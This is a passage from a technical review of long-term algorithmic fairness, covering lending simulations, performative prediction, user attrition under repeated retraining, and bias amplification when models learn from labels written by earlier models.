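The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the lender underestimates how often group B repays. The lender then approves too few people even by its own standards, so a rule that raises the approval rate is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing parity with a different target, which is to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the table, a lender willing to give up 5 units of profit would approve 40% of group B and reach the top of the curve. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which lenders may not have.

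### What changes over many rounds

In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated lending over many rounds, along with college admissions and the allocation of attention. They concluded that looking at a single step gives an incomplete picture of long-term effects. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* gives other researchers the building blocks for such simulations.

A lender can be fair in every round of lending without being fair overall. Suppose it approves 60% of repayers in both groups in the first round and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 repayers in the first round and 300 in the second, while group B has 100 in each. Over both rounds, the lender approves 82.5% of group A's repayers but only 75% of group B's, even though the equal opportunity gap was zero in each round.

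Whether people's prospects converge depends on how they respond to decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) tracks the share of each group that is qualified, meaning able to repay. In its model, people's ability to repay changes, while the score distributions of each group's qualified and unqualified members stay fixed. In the model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people's scores change while the probability of repayment at each score stays fixed.

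If α is the qualified share of a group, its value in the next round is

α′ = g₁α + g₀(1 − α)

where g₁ is the probability that a qualified person stays qualified and g₀ the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how many people the lender approves. In the long run, α settles at g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀), if it settles at all.

An approval may give people resources that help them stay or become qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect, or it may reduce their motivation to improve. In the invented example below, a lender approves 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, then raises those rates to 80% and 30%.

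| | Leg-up effect | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who stay qualified after approval / refusal | 90% / 70% | 70% / 90% |
| Unqualified people who become qualified after approval / refusal | 30% / 10% | 10% / 30% |
| Long-run qualified share, strict lender | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| Long-run qualified share, generous lender | 53.3% | 48.0% |

More generous lending raises the long-run qualified share by about 16 points in one case and lowers it by about 10 in the other.

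Zhang and colleagues compared a lender that follows fairness rules with one that only maximises profit. They proved how the rules affect the long-run gap in qualification between groups, provided each policy leads to a single long-run state.

| Situation | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ only in how they respond to decisions; leg-up effect dominates | Gap narrows or stays the same | Gap narrows or stays the same |
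| Groups differ only in how they respond to decisions; lack of motivation dominates | Gap widens or stays the same | Gap widens or stays the same |
| Groups respond alike, but unqualified people in group B have lower scores; leg-up effect dominates | Gap narrows, or group A falls behind | Gap narrows |
| No gap under profit maximisation, but equally qualified people have different scores in the two groups | A gap appears | A gap appears |

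The result in the third row also requires the profit on a repaid loan to be high enough relative to the loss on a default. In the last row, the lender would have reached equal qualification without a fairness rule, and imposing one disturbs that equality.

Some gaps between groups would persist under any approval policy. With the leg-up numbers above, a group's long-run qualified share is 25% if the lender refuses everyone and 75% if it approves everyone. Suppose that in another group only 60% of qualified people stay qualified after an approval, and only 10% of unqualified people become qualified. That group's long-run share cannot exceed 20%, even if the lender approves everyone, so the two groups' shares can never be equal. Closing the gap would require training or financial support that improves people's chances of becoming or staying qualified after a decision. In the model, such improvements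 always raise the group's long-run qualified share.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated repayment with the American credit data, assuming that the leg-up effect dominates. When black and white borrowers responded alike to decisions, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity could widen the gap when few qualified people stayed qualified after being refused. If black borrowers had worse chances after a decision, inequality increased. The rates may also never settle. In a separate simulation of jail and reoffending, they kept rising and falling in 29% of the settings in which jail made reoffending less likely.

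The choice between the two effects is therefore crucial, but the credit data come from a single point in time and cannot show which one dominates. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment. This research supports a leg-up effect for loans that come with such help, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary loans approved by an algorithm.

### What fairness costs the lender

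Some loans that lose money today may create profitable customers later. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a rule that limits the difference between the groups' average scores. In a single round, a strict version of this rule can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start with almost identical score distributions.

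The cost can be much lower over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang divide applicants into those who are profitable, those whose loans lose money at first but should raise their scores, and those whose loans should lose money without raising their scores. The 75% band in the earlier table belongs to the second group. A lender that lends to this group loses money while the applicants' scores climb, then earns the highest possible profit once they reach the top of the scale.

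Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. A policy that maximised score growth reduced the gap between the groups. It also earned more than a policy that maximised profit in each round and two policies that restricted the gap directly.

Their mathematical guarantee rests on strong assumptions. When borrowers get only one chance per round, everyone worth investing in must already have a very low probability of default, and each success must cut the remaining probability by at least two thirds. The recommended policy also lends only to people who have succeeded so far. The simulation violated the assumption about falling default rates but still produced good results, which suggests that the conclusion holds under weaker assumptions than the proof requires.

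Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy is better for both sides. Their lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the best policy for that weight on historical data. On those data, giving fairness more weight never lowers the lender's cost. Once deployed, however, a policy changes the population it is applied to, an effect studied in the theory of performative prediction. A fairer policy may then cost the lender less.

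Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 83.3%. If an applicant at that level repays and their probability rises to 90%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.4 units. If they default, the lender refuses their next application and loses nothing further. The first loan therefore adds 0.833 × 0.4 = 0.33 units of expected future profit, so lowering the cut-off slightly is profitable whenever repayment improves future prospects.

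This makes a small fairness weight bad for both sides if fairness means improving the result for the worse-off group. Under that definition, the rule never lowers any group's approval rate. If fairness means closing the gap between the groups, the lender may also reject more people in the better-off group. The fairer policy is worthwhile only if the gain from group B exceeds the loss from group A and group B does not overtake group A.

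Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the same American credit data, of whom 12% were black and 88% white. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. On historical data, the lender's most profitable cut-off score for black applicants was about 655.

| Score gain after repayment | Fairness weight below which a fairer policy is better for both sides | Cut-off for black applicants at that weight |
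|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | 550 |

These figures measure fairness by the worse-off group's rejection rate, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. When the lender instead tried to close the gap in rejection rates, with a gain of 75 points, it raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. Ignoring fairness remained cheapest because white applicants were the large majority, so the losses from refusing them outweighed the gains from black applicants.

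When a lender measures success by accuracy, its results can improve because its decisions have made applicants worse off. Suppose it counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. If it refuses a person with a 50% chance of repaying, it is wrong half the time. If it first approves that person, who then defaults and drops to a 20% chance, the next refusal is wrong only 20% of the time.

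Valdrighi and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, black applicants became less likely to repay, yet the lender's accuracy improved. A measure that counted only gains and losses on approved loans did not improve. A fairness measure can mislead in a similar way. If refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do, refusing more people can reduce the number of people refused despite being able to repay, because fewer of those refused can still repay. Valdrighi and colleagues analyze one round of change and leave repeated rounds to future work.

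### Learning about the people a lender refuses

The models so far assume that the lender knows each applicant's repayment probability. In practice, the lender has to learn from selective labels, since it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. One solution is exploration, where the lender approves some applicants it would normally refuse to see whether they repay.

Exploration can hurt both lenders and borrowers. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and its model gives one type of applicant a 60% chance of repaying. If the model is right, 25 trial loans cost the lender about 25 units and lower borrowers' scores by 15 points on average. If the true rate is 85%, the trial earns about 6 units and shows that the lender has been wrongly refusing these applicants. A trial of about this size is usually needed to tell the two cases apart.

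Lenders can also choose more carefully which applicants to give trial loans. For example, a lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment could approve anyone for whom the model's confidence interval extends above 80%. It would refuse someone with an estimate of 78% plus or minus 1 point, but approve someone at 74% plus or minus 8. Groups with few past loans tend to have wider intervals, so they would get more of these tr

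ial loans.

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in these predictions can distort the fairness gap. In the lending table at the start, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender refuses 62% of group B. If its model underestimates repayment among those refused by 10 points, and makes no error for group A, group B's estimated repayment rate is 6.2 points too low, and the gap appears to be 26.2 points instead of 20.

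In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues combine prediction with exploration. Their method, SELLF, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, on the same principle as the urn correction for policing data. It also penalises policies under which accepted and refused applicants differ too much, which encourages the lender to approve some uncertain cases. They tested it in a simulated lending market where the lender started with 1,000 units and applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10. Each repayment raised a score by one and each default lowered it by one.

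| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Lender's reward, including the initial 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which only maximises reward | 38 points | 1,625 |
| POCAR, which measures fairness on accepted applicants | 37 points | 1,627 |
| POCAR with access to everyone's true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF without exploration among the least promising applicants | 5 points | 1,326 |

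POCAR is designed to reduce unfairness, but it barely did so when it had only the outcomes of accepted applicants. SELLF nearly eliminated the gap but reduced the lender's gain by about 61%. Limiting exploration to applicants with at least a 25% chance of approval cut that loss to 48%. Learning accounts for only part of the loss, because the version of POCAR that had every outcome from the start earned even less than SELLF.

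SELLF reduced the reward much less in a simulation of bail decisions, which measured fairness by the gap in accuracy. The gap fell from 9 to 5 points, while the reward fell only from 999 to 991. In a school admissions simulation, SELLF reduced the gap in exam success from 15 to 12 points, and no method reached the target of 5. Admission decisions had less influence there because success depended strongly on where students started.

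Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, simulated ten quarters of lending and compared several forms of exploration, including random approvals among uncertain applicants, approvals weighted by the probability of repayment, and approvals based on confidence intervals. When the recorded outcomes were biased, all of these performed about as well as a lender that did not explore. Training the model on estimated outcomes for refused applicants, as well as on observed outcomes, worked better and reduced the differences between groups without lowering profit. With unbiased records, this method earned slightly less than the others. The researchers chose the type and amount of bias in the artificial data, so the results do not show how much a real lender would gain.

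Lenders that approve some applicants at random can give different answers to two people with the same application, which Lee and colleagues warn may violate European non-discrimination law in some cases. Customers may also see this as unfair, even if it improves later decisions for their group. The benefits can also take a long time to arrive. In earlier simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), policies with random approvals did not overtake fixed ones until the 50th round.

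## When repeated retraining settles, and whether it settles fairly, 2018 onward

Borrowers disappear from a lender's data when they are refused, but users of an online service can also leave by choice, as when non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied when such departures leave a group worse served with each round of retraining on the remaining users.

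If λ is the expected number of users in a group, its value in the next round is

λ′ = λ · ν(R) + b

where R is the model's average loss (a measure of error) on the group, ν(R) is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b is the number of newcomers. Each group's share of the next training set is its λ divided by the total.

Suppose a model must guess one number for everyone. The right answer is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the loss is the squared error. If the groups are equal in size, the best guess is 0, which gives both a loss of 1. If a share e^(−R) of each group's users stay each round, where R is the group's loss, then 37% stay. With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, each group holds steady at about 1,582 users.

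This even split is a fixed point, meaning that another round of retraining leaves it unchanged, but it is unstable. If group A becomes 1% larger and group B 1% smaller, the best guess moves slightly towards A, so fewer people leave A and more leave B. A's lead grows by about 10% per round, doubling roughly every seven rounds. Eventually the model is almost perfect for group A, which gains nearly 1,000 users a round because hardly anyone leaves. Group B still has about 1,019 users, but 98% leave after one round, and its share of the data tends to zero.

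Hashimoto and colleagues proved that an even split between k groups with equal losses is unstable if

M > k · (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

M measures how strongly a change in the mix of groups shifts losses from one group to another. It is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L contains the slope of each group's loss and H is the curvature of the average loss. The right-hand side is large when many users leave anyway, or when their decision depends little on the loss. In the example, M is 4 and the right-hand side is 3.4.

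Less patient users can make the system more stable. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−2R), 86% leave each round and the right-hand side rises to 6.4. A small lead then shrinks by about a third per round, because most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. But if the loss is the absolute error, no retention function can make an even split stable, because the best guess is the median, which jumps to whichever group is larger.

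### Guarding the worst-served group

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the data as collected, training minimises it under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. If the limit is (1/α − 1)², measured in chi-square divergence, the result bounds the loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of users. For groups of 20% or more, the limit is 16. In practice, training minimises the average of

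max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. With a threshold of 2, losses of 1, 2 and 5 count as 0, 0 and 9. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

A group that starts above the minimum share never falls below it if the robust loss stays low enough in every round and the group's share of newcomers is also above the minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in practice. In their simulation of two groups that began with equal size and similar accuracy, standard training usually failed one group after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept that group's accuracy at around 80%.

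They also tested the method on text autocompletion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five standard and five robust models, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%. In 1,000 trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, workers retyped ten tweets in one dialect with a model's help, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

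The researchers fed these answers into the update rule to simulate repeated retraining. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the departures were simulated, and workers typed the dialect they were given rather than their own.

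Another weakness of robust training is that it gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, including errors and data planted by an attacker. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans or criminal justice, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### The condition for convergence

Driving users away is only one way a model changes its future data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory that also covers borrowers whose credit scores change and applicants who adapt to a cut-off. They treat the data as a function of the deployed model and study when repeated retraining reaches a stable model, one that best fits the data it produces.

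Three quantities determine the answer:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. It gives the loss a single lowest point with steep enough sides.
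- **Smoothness (β)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

Changing the model by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to a unique stable model. With a factor of 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

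Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so its successor predicts 1 and produces outcomes of 0, and so on forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common when decisions depend on a cut-off. Choosing at random among several models can help. If a company predicts 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability, half of the outcomes are 1, and no fixed prediction does much better than this mixture. But finding a suitable mixture can take very many deployments, a problem that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses.

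Breaking a condition does not always make retraining diverge. It removes the guarantee, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains.

### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data *it* would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased-coin example in which an event has a 70% chance of happening to one type of person and a 30% chance for another. When a prediction differs from 50%, the true probability moves in the same direction by a quarter of that difference.

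Retraining settles on predictions of 76.7% and 23.3%, which exactly match the true probabilities. The model with the lowest error instead predicts 90% and 10%, although the true probabilities become only 80% and 20%. These exaggerated predictions change people's outcomes and make them more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170.

The distance between the stable and best models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak, but they can be far apart when it is stronger, even if retraining converges. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, and retraining reliably converges to it when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

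### Equal groups that end up unequal

Convergence also does not show whether groups are treated fairly. Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Two groups of video makers both start with a mean of 10 minutes. Promotion adds 0.5 times the prediction to this starting mean for group A, but only 0.2 times the prediction for group B, perhaps because B's videos appear in less prominent places. Each new model predicts each group's latest mean.

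| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Third | 17.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 12.48 | 6.27 |
| Long run | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

This example meets the convergence condition, since γ/β is 1 for the squared error and both feedback strengths are below 1. The final predictions are exactly right for both groups, so an audit comparing errors would find no gap. But the groups, which began equal, now differ permanently by 7.5 minutes.

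Under repeated retraining, predictions for a group settle at s/(1 − f), where s is the group's mean without feedback and f is the strength of its feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives this formula for feedback that varies between inputs and shows that retraining can widen, narrow or remove a gap between groups.

| Mean without feedback (A, B) | Feedback strength (A, B) | Long-run means (A, B) | Change in gap |
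|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0.5, 0.2 | 20, 12.5 | 0 to 7.5 |
| 10, 8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 20, 16 | 2 to 4 |
| 10, 8 | −0.5, −0.5 | 6.7, 5.3 | 2 to 1.3 |
| 10, 8 | 0.2, 0.36 | 12.5, 12.5 | 2 to 0 |

Negative feedback occurs when a prediction undermines itself, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicted would be clear.

The starting model has no effect on these long-run values. If the first model in the video example wrongly predicted 30 for A and 5 for B, retraining would still end at 20 and 12.5. Correcting that model's bias would therefore have little lasting effect, because the gap comes from unequal feedback. In the urn model of policing, by contrast, an early imbalance could last forever.

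Independent data, which no earlier model has influenced, reduces the gap. If half the viewing data came from people who never saw recommendations, the predictions would settle at 13.3 and 11.1, a gap of 2.2. The gap would be 4.4 among viewers who did see recommendations. Independent data also makes convergence easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, retraining can converge with ε as high as γ/((1 − α)β).

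When the feedback strength f is 1 or more, predictions in the video example grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. With a penalty of strength δ, predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − f), provided f is positive and less than 1 + δ. If group A's feedback strength were 1.5, a penalty of 1 would make its predictions settle at 20, while group B's would settle at 5.6. Retraining would then be stable but still unfair.

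A company could also use Hardt's formulas to detect the problem. Group A's first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the mean without feedback is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. The same calculation gives 10 for group B. After two rounds of retraining, the company could discover that the groups were equally popular before promotion. This works only if the averages are precise and neither the feedback nor the underlying means change during those rounds.

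### Adding fairness to the theory

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can become unfair on deployment, before anyone retrains it, when its decisions change the outcomes used to measure fairness. Suppose 50 students in each of two groups would drop out without extra help, and a model identifies 40 of them in each group to receive it. The help works for 30 of the 40 in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B. Of the students who still drop out, the model had identified 10 of 20 in group A (50%) and 30 of 40 in group B (75%). This 25-point gap in equal opportunity arises because the help worked better for group A. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness by what would have happened without the decision, which is harder to observe.

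Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, build future effects into training. They measure long-term unfairness as the gap that arises, through earlier decisions and applicants' changing finances, between groups' chances of getting a later loan. They penalise this gap, along with prediction errors and unfairness at each step, and retrain until the model stabilises. In a simulation of 5,000 applicants, this nearly eliminated the long-term gap, while two common fairness rules let it grow.

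| Method | Long-term gap, step 1 | Long-term gap, step 5 | Accuracy, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 5.8 points | 34.0 points | 91.7% |
| Demographic parity | 18.0 points | 48.1 points | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 8.0 points | 35.2 points | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang | 4.0 points | 0.2 points | 69.2% |

The loss of accuracy is large, and the method had the advantage of using the exact effect of loans on finances. The simulation also gave one group a larger financial gain at every step regardless of loans, so feedback may not explain all of the gap's growth.

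Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) examine the fairness of stable models in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*. In one example, two groups need different predictions, and users leave whichever group has the higher loss. The larger group's share of users rises from 70% to 100%, and the stable model is then perfectly accurate for the users who remain.

In another example, applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 0.5, but they can inflate their scores. Group A, which makes up 70% of applicants, can add 0.2 times the cut-off, while group B can add only 0.01 times the cut-off. Retraining raises the cut-off until it reaches 0.625, which cancels group A's inflation. Accuracy is then 100% for group A and 88% for group B. All of group B's errors are refusals of qualified people, so the equal opportunity gap is about 24 points.

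Fairness methods designed for fixed data can interfere with convergence. Jin and colleagues show that a common penalty on differences in group losses can make the loss non-convex, which removes the convergence guarantee. They also give an example in which robust training alternates forever between predictions of 0.2 and −0.2, because it sets each round's weights from the previous model's errors. Solving the worst-case problem exactly would immediately give a prediction of 0, which is stable and serves both groups equally. The example is therefore a good argument against setting weights this way, but not against the method of Hashimoto and colleagues.

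The alternative from Jin and colleagues is to penalise the square of each group's loss, weighted by the group's size. This raises the cost of serving any group badly and keeps the loss convex. A version that squares each person's loss needs no group labels. Stronger penalties require weaker feedback, however. In their framework, where new data depend on both the model and the previous data, convergence requires

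ε(1 + (1 + 2ρℓ)β/γ) < 1

where ρ is the strength of the penalty and ℓ is the highest possible loss. If β equals γ, ε must be below 0.5 without a penalty and below 0.25 when ρℓ is 1.

Jin and colleagues prove that, for two groups whose members leave when badly served, a stronger group penalty never increases the loss gap at the stable point. The proof assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss. But in their 70/30 example, no finite penalty would stop the smaller group from disappearing, because the best prediction would still favour the majority, whose share of users would keep growing. Their experiments with departing users avoid this by guaranteeing each group a minimum share, such as 2%.

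A model's influence can also help reduce inequality. When groups repay loans at different rates, a lender generally cannot give them equal error rates and also make its approvals equally reliable across groups. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose policies that steer the population towards a state where this conflict disappears. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) seeks a similar result through incentives, without waiting for the population to change, and states explicitly that this involves treating the groups differently.

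### How far the theory reaches neural networks

The original convergence theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions, so no single set of parameters is best.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring changes in predictions instead of parameters. Common losses such as the squared error are strongly convex in the predictions, even when a neural network makes them. Retraining then converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in predictions. If the set of networks is not convex, retraining is guaranteed to reach only a small neighbourhood of a stable model. Sets of fixed-size networks are generally not convex, because the set may contain no network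 that reproduces the average of two others' predictions.

The theorem requires a stricter assumption about the data. Deployment may make some kinds of input rarer, but only within fixed limits, and it may not eliminate any. This excludes the case that matters most in the work on departing users, where a group's share falls to zero. The theorem also assumes that each round of retraining finds the best model for the current data, which training a large network does not ensure.

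Jin and colleagues tested their fairness penalties on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one group and 5–9 as the other. Stronger penalties made the results fairer over 50 rounds, but some runs never settled.

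## Training on labels written by earlier models, 2022 onward

In the theory of performative prediction, people can react to a model in almost any way, which makes the theory's results hard to test on realistic data. Taori and Hashimoto studied a narrower case, a photo-tagging loop in which people take the same kinds of photos and tag them the same way in every round. Only the source of the labels changes, with *m* new labels per round from people and *k* from the latest model. These restrictions made it possible to prove how far bias can grow and compare the result with real neural networks.

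One illustration uses photos of female health workers in which nothing visible separates doctors from nurses. Two thirds of the photos are labeled "nurse", so the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. Doubling the data set with new photos labeled by this classifier raises the share of "nurse" labels from 67% to 83%. A model that assigns "nurse" to a random two thirds of the new photos keeps the share at 67%.

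Sampling labels in this way reduces accuracy. Always guessing "nurse" is right 67% of the time, but random guesses in the correct proportion are right only 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). Sampling also preserves the proportion only on average. If people stopped labelling altogether, the sampler would behave like the urn model of policing with equal crime rates, and the proportion in a small data set could drift a long way by chance.

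Human labels keep the first classifier from raising the share of nurse labels to 100%. If the classifier writes 80% of the new labels and people write the rest, each new batch contains 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 67% = 93% nurse labels. The share in the whole data set rises toward that level, but slowly, because the old data remain. A data set that starts with 50,000 photos and gains 5,000 per round would reach 80% after ten rounds and 91% after ninety.

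The classifier's predictions don't change during this time, since it classified everyone as a nurse from the start, but the labels in the data become less accurate. At 93%, four out of five doctors have the wrong label, so even a better model that could detect a subtle difference between doctors and nurses would have trouble learning it.

### How far bias can grow

Let φ(x, y) be a number calculated from an input x and its label y, such as 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor". A training method is faithful with error δ if, however the same inputs are labelled, the average of φ over the model's predictions is within δ of its average over the training labels. The definition also covers a demographic parity gap, provided the inputs show who belongs to which group.

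The limit on growth follows from a simple argument. Let b be the difference in bias between the current training data and purely human labels.

- The latest model differs from human labels by at most b + δ, because it can add δ to the bias in its data.
- In a new batch, the human labels have a difference of 0 and the model's labels have at most b + δ. The batch as a whole therefore differs by at most k(b + δ)/(m + k).
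- The data can drift no further once this equals b, which happens at b = kδ/m.
- A model trained on those data can add one more δ, for a total of

δ · (m + k)/m

The multiplier (m + k)/m depends only on the share of new labels that the model writes.

| Share of new labels from the model | Multiplier | Limit if δ is 2 points | Limit if δ is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 points | 20 points |
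| 50% | 2 | 4 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 5 | 10 points | 100 points |
| 95% | 20 | 40 points | 400 points |
| 100% | None | No limit | No limit |

In the invented series at the start, where a model added 10 points and people wrote half of the labels, the gap climbed from 20 points towards this limit, 20 + 2 × 10 = 40. The limit is informative when δ is small and people write a fair share of the labels, but not when it allows impossible values, such as a rise of 100 points from a starting share of 70%.

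The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data set gets larger, and that people and the model keep contributing in the same proportions. Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that the model's share could rise quickly after a popular product appears. A rise from 50% to 95% would increase the multiplier from 2 to 20. They also couldn't directly measure δ for every possible labelling, so they used the first model's error as an estimate, which may be too low.

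### Dogs and cooks

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a collection of small synthetic images in ten classes, which Taori and Hashimoto rebalanced so that half of the images showed dogs. They started with 50,000 images, added 5,000 per round and trained a new classifier from scratch each time. Over about 90 rounds, the share of images classified as dogs rose by 0.8 points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the data set had grown tenfold, and a developer would readily accept the small rise in dog predictions for that gain.

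The stability is surprising at first because an image classifier, like the nurse classifier, picks the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with a conjecture called distributional generalization. Under this conjecture, a network that fits its training data almost perfectly also learns the apparently random variation in the labels. When it classifies ambiguous photos, it gives some of them one label and some the other, in roughly the proportions of the training data, so its outputs look like random samples even though it does no sampling.

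That explanation does not work for the second experiment, which used imSitu, the photo collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found that models exaggerate how often women do the cooking. In activities that the photos mostly show women doing, 70% of the people were female, but the first model labelled 90% of them female. With δ at about 20 points, the theorem rules nothing out, because its long-run limits on that share are above 100%: 170% for mostly model-written labels and 110% for an even mix.

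| Female share in mostly female activities | 80% of new labels from the model | 50% of new labels from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 70% | 70% |
| First model's predictions | 90% | 90% |
| Predictions after 16 rounds | 97% | 95% |

Most of the distortion existed before any feedback. The first model added 20 points, and 16 rounds of retraining added another 5 to 7. The later growth still matters, because the retrained models missed half or more of the men that the first model had recognised in these activities. Increasing the share of human labels from 20% to 50% made little difference, at least over this period.

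For activities that mostly showed men, the shift went the other way, with women making up 31% of the people in the photos but less than 10% of the predictions. These opposite shifts could partly cancel out in an overall count of men and women, so an audit would need to examine each activity separately to find them.

### Sampling or picking the likeliest text

The third experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences from the web. The human-written first halves were the inputs, and the completions were the labels. Taori and Hashimoto began with 20,000 human completions, then added 1,000 human and 4,000 model completions per round. They compared two common ways of generating text. Beam search looks for the most probable completion by keeping the ten best partial ones at each step. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, which together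 account for 90% of the probability.

They also tried a remedy based on the idea that a model behaves like a sampler when it fits its training data closely. They deliberately overfitted the model by training it for five times as many steps, then used beam search as before. The arrows in the table lead from the first model to the last.

| | Human text | Beam search | Nucleus sampling | Overfitted model with beam search |
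|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% → 11.5% | 14.5% → 14.5% | about 19% → 17% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.1 | 2.5 → 5.7 | 0.4 → 0.6 | about 0.5 → 0.8 |
| Coherence with the prompt, first model | | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Five-word sequences that also occur in the training data, first model | | 11% | 2% | 25% |

The number of quotation marks is a crude measure of repetition, since the model's degenerate outputs often consisted of long rows of them. With beam search, that number more than doubled. It exceeded the theorem's tighter limit for each round, which is a little under 5 quotation marks by the 13th round. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search is not faithful in the required sense, but it shows that estimating δ from the first model alone is risky.

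The first model produced less toxic text than people had written, and with beam search the feedback loop reduced toxicity further. Feedback amplifies the shifts a model introduces, whether harmful or beneficial. Taori and Hashimoto show that the same proof also applies to a training method that always makes its model less biased than the data, so a well-designed loop could reduce bias over time.

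Toxicity stayed stable under nucleus sampling, even though its rate of 14.5% was well below the 23% in human text. Drift is possible but not certain when δ is large.

Overfitting greatly reduced the growth in quotation marks and kept toxicity closer to the human level. But it also made the text less coherent and led the model to copy far more of its training data, which is a privacy risk if those data contain personal details. Nucleus sampling was about as stable and produced more coherent text with less copying, so overfitting is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as advice to developers. Taori and Hashimoto also tried discarding the 20% or 50% of examples about which the model was least confident. This controlled the growth in quotation marks, but toxicity still drifted.

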